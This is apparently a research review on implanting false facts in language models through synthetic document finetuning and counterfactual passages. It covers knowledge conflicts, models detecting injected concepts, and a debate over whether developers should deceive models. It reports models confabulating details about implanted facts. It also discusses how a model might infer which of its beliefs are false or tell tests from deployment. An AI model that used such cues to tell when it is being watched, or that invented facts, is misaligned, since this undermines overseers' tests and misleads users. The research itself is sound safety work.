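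The preference also depends heavily on how the prompt is written. Changing the prompt from a question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" could change how often a model used its memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Inserting text about plant cells between the contradiction and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it in many newer models. If an experiment uses a single prompt to test whether false training has weakened a model's reliance on memory, the result could therefore depend largely on which prompt was chosen.

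Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect either. Across all six kinds of fact, it lowered the use of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

### Training on altered passages

Some researchers deliberately train models to follow the prompt rather than their memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) devised the standard method, counterfactual substitution. They took passages that answer a question, replaced the answer with another name of the same type, and trained the model to give the new name. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) includes the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The altered passage attributes Ukraine's borders to Brazil, so the expected answer is Brazil.

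This differs from implanting a fact because the prompt contains the false answer during training. Let $x$ be the question, $c'$ the altered passage and $y'$ the false answer. The two kinds of training then lower different losses:

$$-\log q(y' \mid c', x) \quad\text{(altered passage)} \qquad\qquad -\log q(y' \mid x) \quad\text{(implanted fact)}$$

When the passage is in the prompt, the model can copy "Brazil" from it without storing anything about Brazil. Across thousands of passages with unrelated substitutions, the only useful pattern to learn is that the passage contains the answer. An implanted fact, by contrast, has to come from the weights because the prompt doesn't contain it.

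Aharoni and colleagues finetuned T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on different mixtures of passages. Some mixtures included empty or irrelevant passages, for which the right response was "unanswerable".

| Training passages | Accuracy on true passages | Accuracy on altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| True | 79.3% | 66.8% |
| True and altered | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| True, altered, and empty or irrelevant | 78.3% | 85.0% |

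Training on altered passages made the model follow false text much more often, with almost no loss of accuracy on true text. On altered passages, an answer counted as correct if it matched the passage.

The researchers also trained models to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. Given a passage in which the actor Freddie Highmore was the first person on the moon, the best of these models answered Highmore from the passage and Neil Armstrong from memory. But it sometimes gave the passage's answer for both, as it did with a passage that had Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis.

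Without a passage, the two-answer model answered 31.1% of the questions correctly from memory, compared with 27.7% for a model trained only to answer without passages. Many test questions shared their answers with training questions, however, so the higher score may not mean that the altered passages improved recall. On the questions that didn't share answers, the two-answer model scored 7.4% and the other model 9.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 338 questions, so the gap is only eight answers and could be due to chance.

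Unlike the usual method, the two-answer format also protects memory. Every altered passage had the true answer as its target for the memory slot, so the model practised recalling "Ukraine" while it learned to read "Brazil". Aharoni and colleagues didn't test how well the models trained to give only the passage's answer recalled facts without a passage.

### When copying becomes a habit

Following a false premise is only useful if the model can still use the rest of its knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. To answer, the model has to combine the false premise with the fact that the tower is in Paris.

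The researchers tested this in small transformers trained from scratch on a made-up network of entities and relations. The models first learned to combine two stored facts into one they had never seen. They were then finetuned on questions that came with a false premise. The premise changed the first step in a third of the questions, changed the second step in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest, as if the question about the Eiffel Tower came with a premise about New York.

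The models quickly learned the shortcut of repeating the entity named in the premise. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of the training examples were like this. To check whether any finetuning would have had this effect, the researchers taught the same models to write out the intermediate steps of true deductions. Accuracy reached 100%, so ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

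Yamin and colleagues describe the result as a loss of stored knowledge and suggest that learning to override facts makes forgetting worse. The irrelevant-premise test can't establish that on its own, because a model that always copies from the prompt would fail it even if every stored fact were intact.

When the researchers mixed the same kind of questions into the initial training instead, the models learned to handle all three types of premise almost perfectly. They learned faster if a special token marked these questions. The token resembles the masked tag in synthetic document finetuning, which also lets the model tell one kind of text from another.

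Commercial models had the opposite problem. When a premise contradicted what they had learned, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect with close to 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. Their answers sometimes followed the stored fact and sometimes the premise. Finetuning GPT-4o on 160 examples barely helped. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training that rewards factual answers, although they didn't test this.

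Prompt-conditioned SDF also trains a model to accept false statements in its prompt, and some of that acceptance spreads to statements outside the tag. Using a Jacobian lens on these untagged statements, Sutradhar and Roger found an average of 1.74 falsity words among the ten highest-scoring words in the original model, and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same pattern, so the lens probably didn't cause the drop.

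### Which training text favours memory

Nobody explicitly teaches a model during pretraining when to use its memory and when to use the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on controlled text to find out how they learn this. They wanted a model that keeps to memory for facts it knows well and defers to the prompt for unfamiliar ones. Three properties of the text had to occur together:

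- documents repeat the same information
- documents are sometimes inconsistent with themselves
- some facts appear far more often than others

Developers usually regard repetition, inconsistency and uneven frequencies of facts as flaws in training data. A plausible reading is that repetition rewards the model for looking back at earlier text, while occasional inconsistency means that text is not always reliable. The uneven frequencies then give the model some facts worth memorising and others that it can only look up. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern of learning in the pretraining of real models.

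Synthetic documents about 450°F ovens repeat the claim but are consistent by design, which might push a model towards trusting whatever text is in its context. But finetuning uses much less text than pretraining, and Kim and colleagues didn't study implanted facts.

Training on familiar facts can also cause problems. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) draws on work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that models come to ignore supplied documents if they already know the answers to many of their finetuning examples. Such a model can answer without the document, so training strengthens its memory and does little to teach it to read. To avoid this, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* finetunes its model mostly on passages that contradict what the model knows. Following the advice to train only on what a model knows helps to preserve recall, but it may make the model worse at accepting corrections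 from a document.

Anand found that an edited model chose less reliably between its learned answers and documents that contradicted them. This is the closest evidence on falsehoods placed directly in the weights, though falsity may not have caused the drop in reliability.

### Admitting ignorance

Training on false text can improve a model's ability to recognise a missing answer. Aharoni and colleagues trained two-answer models to respond "unanswerable" when a passage was irrelevant to the question. A model trained without altered passages did this for 35.6% of irrelevant passages, compared with 99.5% for a model trained with them.

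The likely reason is that true passages always agree with memory, so a model can give the passage's answer from memory and still be right. When the weaker model was asked who won a wrestling match and given an irrelevant passage, it gave the same name as both the passage's answer and its own. With altered passages, this shortcut produces wrong answers. But the model had learned to report when a passage lacked the answer, which is easier than reporting when it doesn't know the answer itself.

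Synthetic documents offer no such practice, since they state their claims confidently. The results on invented entities are some cause for concern, because a model that treats the Ondari River as real may be less likely to respond that it has no information about it. The test stops after a single word, so it doesn't show whether the model would describe the river's course.

Sutradhar and Roger's sample conversations do contain invented details. They gave a prompt-conditioned version of OLMo 2 the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, then asked how this fitted with Apple's account of starting in Cupertino in 1976. The model replied that the confusion came from Apple rebranding its Cupertino offices as a "global headquarters" in 2006. A version of Qwen, told that Tom Hanks had retired to make pottery, made up a name and town for his studio.

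The researchers drew these examples from answers that a judge had already classed as showing belief in the fact, so the examples can't show how common such inventions are. Models that weren't trained on false facts also invent details. A useful test would be to ask models about made-up rivers before and after SDF and count how often they decline to answer.

### Can a model find its own implanted facts?

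A model that could identify its implanted falsehoods would have kept a valuable form of self-knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by asking finetuned models directly. Some models named the right subject, but probably only because training had made it prominent.

A conversation worked better than a single question. The researchers had a second model, which didn't know the subject, spend four turns helping the first work out what it had learned, and this often led to an accurate identification. The method is useful for an auditor, but it doesn't show that the model recognised anything as false, because several turns also give a prominent subject more chances to come up. Slocum and colleagues advise people who build test models by implanting facts to check for such giveaways, and to keep the document writer from calling the implanted fact surprising.

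Experiments on concepts instead of facts give more direct evidence of self-detection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to represent a chosen concept while the model processed the earlier part of a conversation. They then asked it whether anyone had injected a concept. The model normally answered no, but when the researchers decoded its middle layers into words, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers.

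When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model also got better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would require about 3.17 bits ($\log_2 9$).

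*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether such detection means that a model represents its own state or merely that it reacts to something irregular and then reports it. The paper also discusses a critique by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models notice an anomaly but can't reliably identify the concept, and often fall back on common words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured an improvement in identification, which suggests that their model did more than notice an anomaly, although its identification was still far from perfect.

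Injecting a concept temporarily disturbs a model's activations, whereas implanting a fact changes the weights that produce them, so a model could detect an injected concept yet have no way to detect an implanted fact. Still, the experiment shows that a model's denial is poor evidence that it has detected nothing. If the same is true of implanted facts, asking finetuned models what is false could underestimate what they represent internally.

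Training can also improve detection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a Qwen2.5 model finetuned to notice injections, which detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. The paper cautions that such training may install a mechanism for one task without revealing a general ability. A specialised mechanism might be enough for an auditor looking for implanted facts.

### Should developers deceive their models?

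After Wang and colleagues published their method, some researchers objected to misleading models on purpose. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Latent Introspection*, argued that doing so creates an adversarial relationship and will make models more paranoid and distressed. He also expected the implanted beliefs to be brittle. He compared the models to Communist Party members in the Soviet Union, who could, in the right settings, repeat what *Pravda* printed without truly believing it.

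Samuel Marks, who worked on the method, replied that the worries about paranoia and conflict apply much less to models that exist only for research than to widely deployed ones. He thought developers could remove most of the remaining risk by telling a model that they had used the technique, without revealing which beliefs were false. He compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course includes some false information meant to hinder anyone planning to build a weapon. He argued that most students would still trust the professor on other subjects.

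Kulveit doubted that developers can keep research and deployment apart. Safety researchers want a test model's situation to look as much like deployment as possible, so a deployed model may reasonably wonder whether it is in a test. If developers disclose the technique only to deployed models, a model can use the presence or absence of the disclosure as a clue to which situation it is in. If models can't tell the two situations apart, distrust learned in one may carry over to the other. Marks conceded that he was unsure about this. He wanted developers to be able to make honest offers that a model would believe, and acknowledged that researchers already tell models many false things in the laboratory.

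*Alignment pretraining could backfire* extends the worry to documents about well-behaved AI systems, which some developers add to pretraining data hoping that the model will imitate those systems. The post speculates that a capable model will recognise these documents as fabricated and identify with a familiar fictional character, the child who rebels after discovering that its parents lied about the world. It cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to discount unreliable sources.

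Replies to the post pointed out that there was no direct evidence for this, and that cited sources made little difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. The post's author answered that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, while one project that added such documents to pretraining used 11 billion. Another reply argued that to resent such documents, a model would need to understand its situation during pretraining or remember the documents in detail later. Even then, it would have seen many other kinds of synthetic text and would have little reason to resent these in particular.

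Experiments have tested only the argument about brittleness. Telling models that they had recently been finetuned on false information only slightly lowered their belief in the implanted facts, and a model trained on thousands of descriptions of the technique still learned an implanted fact as well as usual. This is evidence against Kulveit's prediction for the models tested, except on egregious claims, which are easier to dislodge. More capable models may behave differently. Slocum and colleagues warn that a model that is intelligent enough and knows about the technique might use traces of the training documents to infer which of its facts are false.

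One participant in the discussion of Wang and colleagues' work proposed a stricter test, in which researchers would implant 100 false facts, train the model to distinguish 50 of them from true ones, and see whether it could then identify the other 50. The training would give the model a strong incentive to use any sign it has that a fact is false. He didn't expect the test to show that the models in those experiments truly believed the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues later trained adversarial probes that follow the same logic, and these detected most of the implanted falsehoods. But the probes read activations directly, so they don't show what a model could report.

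Experiments have not yet established the claims about paranoia, distrust and the benefits of disclosure. The entity test does not support the idea that false training makes a model doubt what it knows, since the model's confidence in real entities held steady and it became more credulous. But that test had an 8-billion-parameter model judge rivers, and the result may not apply to a capable model reasoning about its developers' honesty. To test the effect of disclosure, researchers could implant the same falsehoods in two copies of a capable model, tell only one copy about the technique, and compare how much each believes true statements from its developers on unrelated subjects.
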